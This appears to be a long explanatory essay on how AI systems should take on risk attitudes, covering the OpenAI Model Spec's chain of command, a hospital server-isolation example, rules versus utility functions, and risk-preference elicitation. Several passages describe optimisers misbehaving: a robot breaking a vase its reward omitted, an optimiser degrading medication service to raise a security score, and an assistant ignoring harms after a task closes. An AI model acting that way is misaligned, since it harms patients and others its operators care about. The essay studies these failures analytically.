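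Which model fits depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes a bet that could have wiped out the client's savings. The bet pays off, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If the client values caution only as a way of getting money, they have lost nothing. But if they also care about not having such risks taken with their savings, the adviser has deprived them of something despite the profit. The first view suits a system that serves as a tool, and the second suits one that serves as a proxy. A hospital board might well take the second view if it learned that its responder had taken such a risk with a drug round, even if the risk paid off.

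There are many degrees of developer control between the two models. A system could copy its user's attitude to risk except where that attitude is unreasonable, or start from a default that the user can partly adjust. The developer could also set the attitude separately for each domain, so that a financial assistant is more cautious than one that books restaurants.

Developers have a moral stake in the choice because they owe users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between negligence and recklessness in failing this duty. Someone who has never had their car's brakes checked is negligent, while someone who drives knowing that the brakes are bad is reckless. To avoid negligence, a developer should test its system with different attitudes to risk before release and tell users the results. A developer that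 has those results could still be reckless in what it offers. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a responsible company could offer a financial assistant that puts all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, even if the client chose it from a menu. The user's informed choice relieves the developer of some responsibility, but perhaps not all. Clatterbuck and colleagues do not propose a general limit, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and the setting.

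They also consider the worry that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, since the user did not control it, the developer did not choose the particular action, and the machine cannot take the blame. Following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, they answer that such actions are usually the joint work of the system and the people who supervise it. They compare two crashes from 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. If the driver had been told to watch the road and take over, holding the driver accountable could make sense. A Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. If its passenger had no supervising role, and Google's engineers monitored the car and updated its software, then Google was at least partly responsible, which the company accepted.

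Thoma is less confident that responsibility can be divided so neatly. If a manufacturer makes its cars cautious because each owner would want that, and the fleet almost certainly kills more people as a result, it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for the total. If it makes them risk-neutral instead, an owner may watch the car save nobody when it could have saved one person for sure, and it seems unfair to blame the owner for that. One setting cannot satisfy both manufacturer and owner, so she thinks designers must decide whose point of view to take before they can frame the decision.

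Developers often do not know the user's attitude to risk. Buchak advises them to assume the most cautious attitude within reason until the user indicates otherwise. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but can repair them and arrive late without asking anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues agree that this intuition is common but question it. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client will probably make the client miss out on gains, which is also a loss. The advice is also hard to apply to the medication server, because patients may be harmed whether the server is isolated or left connected, so it is unclear which action is the cautious one.

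### Matching the person who decides

Paté-Cornell thinks a system's attitude to risk has to match the decision-maker's. Someone therefore has to identify the decision-maker's attitude and the one already encoded in the system, and be able to change the latter. Any of these steps can fail. The analyst may not know who will use the system, or the system may advise a group whose members disagree. The encoded attitude may also reflect choices that many people made in the past, in different conditions.

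The system that advised the patient who declined the surgical test was averse to risk in order to protect patients, and it apparently based its advice on the risk to the general population. Neither answer to the moral proxy problem would recommend quite that. A proxy for the patient would have used her own, more relaxed attitude to risk, while a proxy for the whole health service should, if Thoma is right, have been risk-neutral. The advice may instead have come from giving heavy weight to missed cancers, with no special aversion to risk, and the patient could have told the difference only by seeing the system's parameters. According to Paté-Cornell, patients seldom have that information. Most may not realise that a recommendation reflects preferences as well as facts, so they may follow it simply because the system has more information than they do.

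Two of Paté-Cornell's other cases show why setting the system's attitude to risk once may not be enough. A skipper can build an attitude to risk into a racing yacht's AI system before the start, but may want to take bigger chances once a rival pulls ahead. Emirates Team New Zealand, which won the America's Cup in 2024, involved its owner, its skipper and some of the crew in designing its system from the beginning, but the skipper still had to make critical decisions during the race. For armed drones, Paté-Cornell wants commanders to be able to observe an automated attack and stop it, though she concedes that this may also make the system vulnerable and less effective.

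Her last case is the self-driving car. She imagines a dashboard knob that lets passengers set how much risk the car takes, and notes that a crash at a high setting might raise liability issues. The passenger chose the setting, but the manufacturer built and sold a car that could drive that way. By Clatterbuck and colleagues' standard, a manufacturer that knew the top setting was dangerous would be reckless to include it. The obvious remedy is to narrow the knob's range, which gives part of the decision back to the manufacturer.

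Narrowing the knob's range does not help the pedestrian, who did not choose the setting. The argument for matching is strongest in the medical case because the patient who made the decision would also have had the cancer. In the car, the passenger also decides for people outside it. A hospital's security manager is more like the passenger, since a wrong decision about the medication server would mostly harm people on the wards.

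### How AI companies divide the authority

The problem is especially acute for a company that sells a general-purpose language model, because thousands of operators with different attitudes to risk use the same model. OpenAI addresses it with the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "developer" here is a business that builds something on OpenAI's model, so the hospital, the operator in the running example, would be the developer.

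OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain of command in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority that determines what the model should follow when instructions conflict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the one before it and found the chain essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, so neither operators nor users can alter them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines have even less authority, and implicit context can override them.

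Operators have wide latitude below the root level. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model was meant to obey operators and users unless an instruction fell into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A hospital's rule about when to isolate a server would normally fall outside those categories, so the hospital can set its own tolerance for risk. Operators cannot remove certain protections for users. In *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, McKay reports that under an earlier version, operators could choose the model's style and role but could not have it mislead users. Operators also cannot lift the root-level limits on exposing private information and breaking the law.

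In October, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level to the user level, so anyone with at least a user's authority can now explicitly waive this principle. A side effect is something a task causes that isn't its goal, such as medication orders stopping when a server goes offline. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A related rule at the root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. An agent that suspects the night's alert is only a drill should still assume that isolating the medication server would stop real orders.

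Most operators will not have written instructions for most events. In those cases, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to understand people's intentions well enough to exercise good judgement. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. But OpenAI does not want the model to treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The model can point out a consequence the person has overlooked, but should then leave the choice to them.

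The chain of command thus combines Thoma's two answers. The model acts as the operator's proxy, within limits, when the operator has given an instruction. If nobody has given one, it uses a default that OpenAI chose for everyone. Because that default applies to millions of cases, it is a high-level decision, and Thoma's argument implies that it should be risk-neutral. But every copy of the model shares the same training and may share the same blind spots, so many copies can make the same error at once. That is a reason for the default to lean towards asking, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo.

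Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as made of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. Ranked rules should make it easier for an operator to predict which instruction will take precedence. A model with sound character may do better in unforeseen situations that no instruction covers, but the operator has less to check in advance.

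### One request under two operators

Suppose a technician on the night shift asks an assistant built on OpenAI's model to take a machine off the network because the machine keeps contacting an unfamiliar address. The assistant can isolate machines, and the detector estimates a 30 percent chance of an attack.

In an engineering laboratory, the operator tells the assistant to isolate any machine that a technician reports, since the staff can rebuild it. When a technician reports a machine, the assistant isolates it immediately. In a hospital, the operator tells the assistant never to isolate a server that handles medication without the duty manager's approval, and to page the manager if a technician asks for a server to be isolated. When a technician asks, the assistant pages the manager and tells the technician that the server is still connected and why.

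The technician might answer that the side effects don't matter and the assistant should go ahead. In the laboratory, this answer makes no difference. At the hospital, the technician has waived a principle that users may waive, but the hospital's instruction has more authority, so the assistant leaves the server connected until the manager replies.

Suppose the hospital's instructions do not mention medication. Given only the first request, the assistant should notice what the server does, warn the technician that orders would stop, and perhaps offer to block the one suspicious address instead. If the technician insists, the assistant would probably isolate the server, because no hospital instruction forbids it. The decision would then reflect the technician's tolerance for risk, whether or not the hospital shared it.

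### Objections to the latitude and to the limits

The hospital and the technician can instruct the model, but the patients waiting for their drugs can't. OpenAI does ask its models to act with care, which, Newsroom America reports, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. But a general value may not count for much against a specific instruction from an operator who has decided that an hour without medication orders matters little. The best defence of giving operators this latitude is that the hospital knows its wards and is legally responsible for them, whereas OpenAI has never seen them. That defence is weaker for operators who bear little of the harm they risk.

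Some will also object that the model defers too easily to its user. A technician who has been awake for twenty hours may insist on something they would regret by morning, and a model that can predict the regret will warn them and then help anyway. OpenAI accepts this because a model that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. The model could also be wrong about them, and they could not easily correct it while it was overruling them. An operator who wants more protection than a warning can add it, as the hospital does by requiring the manager's approval.

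The opposite complaint about the limits is that they give too much power to whoever writes them. In an earlier version of the Spec, some rules stood outside the chain of command. When OpenAI moved them inside it, Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever holds the top level can change all the others. Thoma worries more broadly that if designers and regulators set the attitude to risk, companies and governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves, and may not decide as those individuals would have. Publishing the rules reduces the danger somewhat because outsiders can compare versions, as Mowshowitz did, but it does not give a hospital any say in the next revision.

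An operator also needs to know how the model will act in a close case, such as a 30 percent alert that an instruction only partly covers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers supported by several considerations, so they teach little about the difficult cases. The Spec also describes how the models should behave, which may differ from how they do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only use will show how closely they follow it. A hospital would therefore do better to try the model on a test machine before using it on the medication server.

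## Writing the policy as rules, goals or a utility function

The hospital in the last example gave its assistant a rule to page the duty manager before isolating any server that handles medication. It could instead have stated a result it wanted, such as uninterrupted medication orders, or given each outcome a numerical value. In *An artificial intelligence perspective on autonomic computing policies*, Kephart and Walsh (2004) called these three forms action rules, goals and utility functions. They were writing about autonomic computing, a field IBM launched in 2001 to build computer systems that manage themselves according to objectives set by people. The forms differ in how much of the reasoning the policy's author does in advance and how much the software does when an event occurs.

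### The hospital's policy in three forms

An action rule names an event, a condition on the context and the action to take, so engineers call it an event-condition-action rule. In policy-based management, administrators keep such rules in a separate store, where they can change them without rewriting the software that applies them. With the error costs used earlier, the hospital's rules for an intrusion alert would be:

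- If the machine is a test machine and the probability of an attack is above 0.09, isolate it.
- If the machine is the medication server and the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, page the duty manager.
- If the machine is the medication server and the probability is above 0.9, isolate it.
- Otherwise, leave the machine connected.

To apply action rules, the software only has to find the matching line. Calinescu's *Run-Time Connector Synthesis for Autonomic Systems of Systems* points out that a system can follow such rules without any model of what its actions will do. The person writing the rules needs that model, and has to work out figures such as 0.09 before the first alert arrives. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, objects that this requires intimate knowledge of low-level details, when the aim was to free administrators from them.

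Rules also depend on the estimates their author made when writing them. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) contrasts a static policy, which relies on estimates made at design time, with a planner that computes the value of each action from what it observes while running. Suppose moving the wards to paper forms took forty minutes when the hospital wrote its rules. If a few drills cut that to eight, the rules will still reflect the forty-minute estimate until someone revises them.

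A goal describes acceptable outcomes and leaves the choice of action to the software. The hospital might write, "Within fifteen minutes of an alert, bring the chance that an attacker is still connected below 5 percent, and never interrupt medication orders for more than ten minutes." Isolating the test machine meets this goal. For the medication server at a probability of 0.7, leaving it connected fails the first requirement and isolating it at once fails the second. Moving the wards to paper before isolating the server might satisfy both. Whoever writes the goal doesn't have to think of that plan, but the software needs a good enough model of the hospital to find it.

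Language-model agents usually work from goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to generate a course of action at run time, so a robot that follows a fixed path does not count. It also raises the questions of who may change a goal and when an agent should abandon one. A hospital that writes a goal for its agent has to answer both, whereas a rule stops applying when its condition no longer holds.

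A goal also divides outcomes into only two classes. If two plans both meet it, or both fail it, the software has no principled way to choose between them. *Unity*, by Chess, Segal and colleagues, makes this point with an example of two applications that each have a minimum speed. One serves an automated process that gains nothing from extra speed, and the other serves people waiting at a screen. The owner would want any spare capacity to go to the people, but the two minimum speeds don't express this.

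A utility function can assign value to extra speed for the people and none for the automated process. For the medication server, the hospital would enter only its costs for a needless isolation, a missed attack and an escalation. The software would then calculate that an alert at 0.7 should go to the duty manager.

| Form | Who does the reasoning | What the author must know | What a reader can check |
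|---|---|---|---|
| Action rules | The author, in advance | Which action is best in each case | What the system will do in a given case |
| Goals | The software, by planning | Which outcomes are acceptable | Whether an outcome met the goal |
| Utility function | The software, by predicting and comparing | How much each outcome matters | Whether the numbers match the operator's priorities |

Rewriting a policy in another form can change the resulting decisions. Calinescu gives a policy for sharing servers among services in all three forms. To see how they differ, suppose a data centre has six servers. A service with priority 3 needs at least four of them, a service with priority 2 needs one, and the operator would like half as many again in reserve, rounded up.

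The action rule works only when there are enough servers. Here it allocates six to the first service and two to the second, but only six are available. The goal gives a service nothing until every service with a higher priority has its full reserve, so the first service gets all six servers and the second shuts down. The utility function multiplies each service's priority by a score that rises with its number of servers. Giving all six to the first service is worth 3 and splitting them four and two is worth 3.5, so the servers are split and both services run. An operator who had said only that the first service "has priority" might have meant either the goal's result or the utility function's.

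### How sets of rules grow and conflict

Suppose the right response to an alert depends on four facts: the kind of machine, the time of day, how many staff are on duty and how far the attack has spread. If each fact can take three values, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cases. A fifth such fact raises the total to 243. A single rule such as "isolate test machines" can cover 27 of the 81 cases, but someone still has to consider whether any of those 27 should be exceptions. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, expected that experts would need help to write rule sets of this size and hoped that machine learning would do much of the work. Language models can now draft such rules from ordinary prose, but someone must check the drafts.

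A utility function can be much shorter. The hospital might start from a baseline harm of isolation and add two adjustments for each of the four facts, which takes nine numbers. That is enough only if the facts matter independently, and they don't. A drug round makes isolation far more harmful on the medication server but no more harmful on a test machine. Allowing every pair of facts to interact adds 24 numbers. The total of 33 is still fewer than 81, but most people would find it harder to supply those numbers than to name an action for each case.

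Large rule sets also contain conflicts. Suppose the security team writes "isolate compromised servers" and the nursing director writes "never interrupt patient care". Each rule is sensible, but an attack on the medication server triggers both. There are three common ways to resolve such a conflict.

The author can rank the rules by priority, and the software follows the highest-ranked one that applies. This always gives an answer if no two rules share a rank. But the ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake in each case. If patient care ranks first, the software would leave an attacker connected for days to avoid a one-minute interruption. Someone also needs the authority to rank the nursing director's rule against the security team's.

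Under the specificity method, the narrower of two conflicting rules applies, on the assumption that its author had the exception in mind. For example, "Do not isolate the medication server" would override "isolate compromised servers". The method fails on the hospital's two actual rules because neither is narrower than the other. Some compromised servers play no part in patient care, and many interruptions to care don't involve a compromised server.

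Default denial forbids any action that no rule permits. Designers usually pair it with the principle that a prohibition overrides a permission when both apply. Together they suit access control, where refusing to let someone open a file rarely does much harm. On the medication server, they forbid isolation and leave the attacker connected. If the hospital had instead treated continued connection as the action that needs permission, the same principles would have shut the server down. The supposedly safe default therefore depends on which option the policy's author thinks of as doing nothing.

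| Method | Result for an attack on the medication server |
|---|---|
| Priority, with security ranked first | Isolate |
| Priority, with patient care ranked first | Leave connected |
| Specificity | No answer |
| Default denial, with isolation needing permission | Leave connected |

None of these methods uses the probability of an attack or how serious an error would be. Rules often conflict because two people value outcomes differently, and these methods resolve the conflict without measuring that difference.

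### What software can check in a set of rules

The outline of a textbook on policy technology at InformIT includes conflict checking, coverage checking and what-if analysis. A conflict check looks for any event and context that would trigger two incompatible rules. A coverage check looks for cases that no rule matches. In a what-if analysis, the policy's author tests a proposed change, for example by replaying last year's alerts, to see which decisions it would alter.

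A program can try all 81 cases. Policies with names, groups and numerical ranges have too many cases for that, so newer languages use logic. XACML, an established standard for access rules, requires policy authors to state how conflicting rules combine. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language, denies requests by default and lets one "forbid" rule override any number of "permit" rules. Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into logical formulas, and a solver then checks whether a property holds for every possible request. The hospital could use such a tool to prove that no rule lets a contractor isolate a clinical server, or that a tidied-up set of rules permits exactly what the old one did.

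These proofs cover only the rules as written. A solver cannot detect that the label on a machine is out of date. It also cannot find the conflict between "isolate compromised servers" and "never interrupt patient care" until someone has listed which actions interrupt patient care. Kephart describes the same difficulty with a database that must answer queries and make a daily backup. One component calculates that the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth, while another calculates that the backup must start immediately at high priority. It is hard to tell whether these plans conflict, because one is stated as an amount of bandwidth and the other as a start time and a priority.

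### The Unity data centre

IBM's researchers tried utility functions on a working prototype called Unity, which had three servers to share between a simulated share-trading website and a long-running batch job, which processes data with nobody waiting for each result. The website was worth up to 1,000 when pages loaded quickly, and its value fell steeply to zero at response times around 30 milliseconds. The batch job was worth 200 with one server, 300 with two and 350 with three (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004, *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*).

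Each application had its own manager, a program that estimated how much value the application would produce with each possible number of servers. The website's manager based its estimates on response times that the researchers had measured beforehand with one, two and three servers at several levels of demand. A separate program, the arbiter, collected the estimates and chose the division of servers with the highest total value. Because the arbiter had only these estimates and no information about web pages or batch jobs, the researchers could add a new kind of application without changing it.

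Walsh and colleagues report a 575-second run in which demand on the website rose and fell. At first, one server gave the website a utility of nearly 1,000. A second server would have added almost nothing to the website's utility but added 100 to the batch job's, so the batch job had two. When demand rose, the website needed a second server to stay fast, so the arbiter moved one over from the batch job, whose utility fell by 100.

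At peak demand, the arbiter moved all the website's servers to the batch job. Even three servers could no longer reduce the website's response time enough to have any value, while the batch job could use them to produce a value of 350. When demand eased, three servers could again produce a value of nearly 1,000 for the website, so the arbiter moved all three back.

The arbiter did what the functions implied, but few people reading them would have predicted that the website would have no servers at the busiest moment. An owner might also have preferred a slow website to none at all, but the function gave both a value of zero, so the arbiter treated them as equal. Later in the run, the researchers moved the website's steep fall in value from 30 to 40 milliseconds, without changing the allocation method. At the next peak, three servers were enough to give the website some value.

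A utility function gives the operator consistent trade-offs. The arbiter trades a faster website against a faster batch job at the same rate in every decision. Separate rules can easily imply different rates. If one rule isolates the payroll server at a 20 percent probability of attack and another isolates the billing server at 60 percent, the first implies that a missed attack is four times as bad as a needless isolation, and the second implies that it is only two-thirds as bad. Unless the servers really differ that much, the hospital could reduce its average loss by moving the two thresholds closer together. Chess and colleagues add that an operator may be able to split a utility function mathematically among the parts of a system, so that the parts' values add up to the original, whereas a high-level rule often has no natural division.

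Individual decisions become harder to predict for the same reason. The number of servers the website gets depends on the website's utility function, the batch job's, the measured response times and current demand. To predict the next allocation, a person would have to repeat the arbiter's calculation.

Unity showed that the method works, but the published run, with two applications on three servers, included no comparison with a rule-based system. It also left out the value lost while a server moves from one application to another, which would have made the sudden moves at the peak look less attractive. *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) describes how IBM later brought the idea into two commercial products, and reports experiments with software that moved work onto fewer machines and switched off the rest. The software saved up to 65 percent of the power without breaking its performance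 agreements. The results varied a good deal among the three utility functions tried, one of which allowed a 10 percent loss of performance for a 10 percent saving in power.

Utility functions depend on people being able to supply the numbers. Kephart, a leading advocate of them, conceded in 2005 that people find them difficult and awkward to specify.

### Cases the author did not foresee

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose authors decide in advance what counts as a breach, from standards, which leave that judgment to whoever applies them. "No interruption longer than ten minutes" is a rule, and "no unreasonable interruption" is a standard. The rule is easy to apply and predict, but it forbids an eleven-minute interruption that harms nobody and allows a nine-minute one during a resuscitation. A standard can handle both cases sensibly, but two people may apply it differently. When an automated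 system applies a standard, the software or the person it escalates to has to judge each case.

Even rules that seem easy to program can need exceptions. Kephart gives the example of patching an operating system every four months. Administrators find good reasons to postpone an update, such as software that might stop working or a system too busy to take down. Colleagues at IBM who watched administrators at work concluded from early results that writing policy involves far more revision than designers had imagined.

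Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, which scores its behaviour, with a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting more terms is costly, and some terms are impossible to describe clearly or verify. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper concludes that errors in reward functions are likewise routine and largely unavoidable.

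People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, where a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that they would feel guilty about breaking it or that a court or employer would hold them responsible. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such implied terms, so it breaks the vase, as Alice's robot did. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery.

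They conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems draw on such outside norms. In 2018 it was unclear how a machine could do this. Language models have since learned a great deal about ordinary expectations from human writing, and a model given the instruction "isolate compromised servers" may well infer that the author did not want patients to miss their drugs. It is less likely to infer how a particular hospital weighs a late dose against a stolen record, because that is not a general norm.

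It is sometimes better to leave a gap in a contract. Parties who expect to learn more may plan to renegotiate, or leave a dispute to a judge who will have better information. A hospital's policy can likewise defer decisions through escalation and scheduled reviews. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on an economic result about work that is only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though the scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a hospital that rates its responder by how quickly it isolates machines risks having it neglect everything the hospital doesn't measure.

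### What an optimiser does with whatever is left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for optimising systems. In its model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world but gives a robot a utility function that covers only some of them. The robot then raises its score as far as physical limits allow. If it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

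That may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it does unlimited harm. The person always wants more of every attribute, and the attributes compete for limited resources. In symbols, the person's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s, and so does a constraint C(s) that has to stay at or below zero. For every level of utility u, the set of states with

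C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more. Finally, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, a robot that optimises any incomplete function without limit eventually brings the person's utility below any level one cares to name. A better optimisation method doesn't help.

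For example, let x be the hospital's security and y its medication service, each on a scale where zero is acceptable and negative numbers are worse. The hospital values the sum x + y, but the optimiser's function contains only x. Staff and equipment are limited, so eˣ + eʸ can be at most 2.

| Security (x) | Medication service (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | 0.490 | −0.510 |
| 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
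| 0.490 | −1.000 | −0.510 |
| 0.690 | −5.000 | −4.310 |
| 0.693 | −10.000 | −9.307 |

The hospital starts in the top row with weak security, and the optimiser's early changes are a real improvement. A trial that ended at the second row would be a complete success. In the last step, the optimiser gives up 5 units of medication service for 0.003 of security, because the trade still raises the value of its function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about ranking online content, where the designer includes two of the four attributes and true utility eventually falls whichever two are included.

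The theorem describes optimisation that continues indefinitely, so it has little bearing on a responder that chooses once among isolating, waiting and paging a manager. It is more relevant to an agent that controls firewalls, logins and software and works for months to raise a security score. There is also a limit to how bad real attributes can get. A medication service can't get worse than a complete halt, although that would already be serious for a hospital.

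A policy can also leave out later consequences. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. Nothing that happens after the user leaves counts for the assistant, but the user may still have to deal with the effects of a disruptive answer. The assistant can therefore accept risks that the user would refuse. Likewise, if a responder's score for an alert becomes final when the alert closes, a backlog of drug orders the next morning would not affect that score.

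Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult to build because the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed for it. The second is for the person to update the function at regular intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot takes nothing from omitted attributes beyond what it uses to raise its score, and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. A responder that acts in two minutes under a policy that managers review once a year does not meet the second condition.

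### Hard limits with optimisation inside them

The usual response to these problems is to combine the forms. The operator sets a few hard limits, and the software optimises among the actions within those limits. Calinescu's utility function does this by giving a value of minus infinity to any plan that uses more servers than exist, so no benefit elsewhere can offset it. The hospital could tell its responder to choose the action with the lowest average cost among those expected to stop medication orders for no more than ten minutes.

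In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the limit sets a minimum level for the medication service, so the optimiser can no longer keep reducing it for gains elsewhere. A separate program can also enforce the limit by blocking any forbidden action, and a reader can check that program without understanding the optimiser.

However, a limit protects only what its author thought to include, and the optimiser will use up whatever the limit allows. If the utility function doesn't penalise delays below ten minutes, it scores a one-minute delay no better than a nine-minute one. The hospital therefore needs to set a penalty for each minute of delay as well as a maximum.

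Hard limits also fail badly when the system can't meet them. Kephart's example is a data centre that must keep every temperature sensor below a maximum. His first utility function is zero if any sensor exceeds the maximum, so one overheated sensor scores the same as ten, although most administrators would much rather have one. As long as one sensor is too hot, cooling the others doesn't raise the score. He solves this with a soft limit, where the score falls steeply but smoothly around the maximum. With the steepness he uses, one sensor a degree too hot cuts the score to about 12 percent, and ten such sensors cut it to less than a billionth.

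With a soft limit, a large enough benefit elsewhere can again outweigh the harm. That may be acceptable for a server room that runs one degree too warm, but few hospitals would accept it for patients' drugs. The hospital could keep its ten-minute limit hard and add a rule for nights when every option breaks it. The system would then page the duty manager and meanwhile take the action with the shortest expected interruption.

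## How well people can state their risk preferences

Whether the hospital writes rules, goals or a utility function, someone on its staff has to supply the figures, such as the cost of a missed attack or the longest interruption the wards can bear. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to get such figures from people, mostly by asking them about small sums of their own money. They call this elicitation, which covers any method of learning people's preferences or beliefs by asking or observing them.

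### Three kinds of lottery question

A multiple price list is a series of choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, with the odds of the better prize rising in each row. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce the best-known list, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In its fourth row, the safer lottery pays $2.00 with a 40 percent chance and $1.60 otherwise, while the riskier one pays $3.85 with a 40 percent chance and $0.10 otherwise. The safer lottery is worth more on average, at $1.76 against $1.60. In the fifth row the chances are 50 percent and the riskier lottery is worth more, at $1.98 against $1.80, so a risk-neutral person switches there. Someone who switches later accepts lower average winnings in exchange for less risk, and the amount they give up measures their risk aversion. Between 56 and 81 percent of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse, depending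 on the conditions.

The hospital could build a similar list for any server. Each row would give a probability of attack, from 10 percent to 90 percent, and the manager would choose between isolating the server and leaving it connected. The probability at which the manager switches to isolating the server would be the action threshold.

Price lists are tiring to fill in, and people may drift towards the middle or the end of the column. Random lottery pairs are easier, because participants only choose between two lotteries, but no single answer reveals an attitude to risk, so a statistical model has to estimate one from many answers. An ordered lottery choice needs only one answer, because participants pick their favourite from a ranked menu. In one German version, people imagine winning €100,000 and decide how much of it to put into an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in two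 years. Investing everything yields €125,000 on average, and researchers are mainly interested in how much less than the full €100,000 people invest.

### How poorly the methods agree

The same person can appear cautious on one test and risk-seeking on another, which suggests that these methods don't measure a single underlying attitude. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six tests with real money at stake, including Holt and Laury's lotteries, a card game, and a game in which players pump up a virtual balloon that may burst. Nobody came out as risk-seeking in the balloon game, while 79 percent did in the card game. Only 13 percent of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tests, compared with about 9 percent when the researchers shuffled the results among participants so that any agreement was due to chance.

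The tests ranked people in different orders. Correlations between the tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that measures of the same trait should correlate at 0.5 or more. Poor numeracy did not explain the disagreement, and correcting for measurement error changed it little. The fitted parameters, which an automated system would need, also varied between tests. The typical participant weighed losses 1.64 times as heavily as equal gains on a price list, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card game.

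In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and found an average correlation of 0.17 between them. They also estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
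|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts, such as drinking | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Lotteries and games | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Correlations between measures of different kinds were around 0.1 or lower. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed, so making each test more precise would probably not make them agree.

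### Behaviour and self-reports

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against calibrating an AI system with people's choices between hypothetical lotteries. Holt and Laury's participants took fewer risks when the winnings were real than when they were hypothetical. Raising the stakes also made them more cautious, but only when the money was real. *Risk Aversion and Incentive effects* (2005) objects that the order of the tasks may explain the effect of higher stakes. A later review by Holt and Laury found little evidence that choices in such tasks account for the risks people report taking in ordinary life.

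Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer records of what people have done, because the system will take the same kind of actions. An investment assistant could study its user's past trades. The hospital could similarly use its log of past alerts, although a log shows what staff did and rarely the options they rejected. What staff did on a busy night may also reflect their workload rather than their preferences.

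The other source Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer is a general question, such as how willing someone is to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude to risk. Asking about particular past events works less well, since people forget the details and tend to flatter themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues would use the general answer to sort users into five broad classes. For an international flight, a travel assistant would plan for someone who answers 0 or 1 to reach the airport six hours before departure, someone in the middle three hours, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour. They keep the classes coarse because a finer scale would mostly fit noise. The system could then adjust to the user's behaviour in one domain, such as travel, without applying the change to another.

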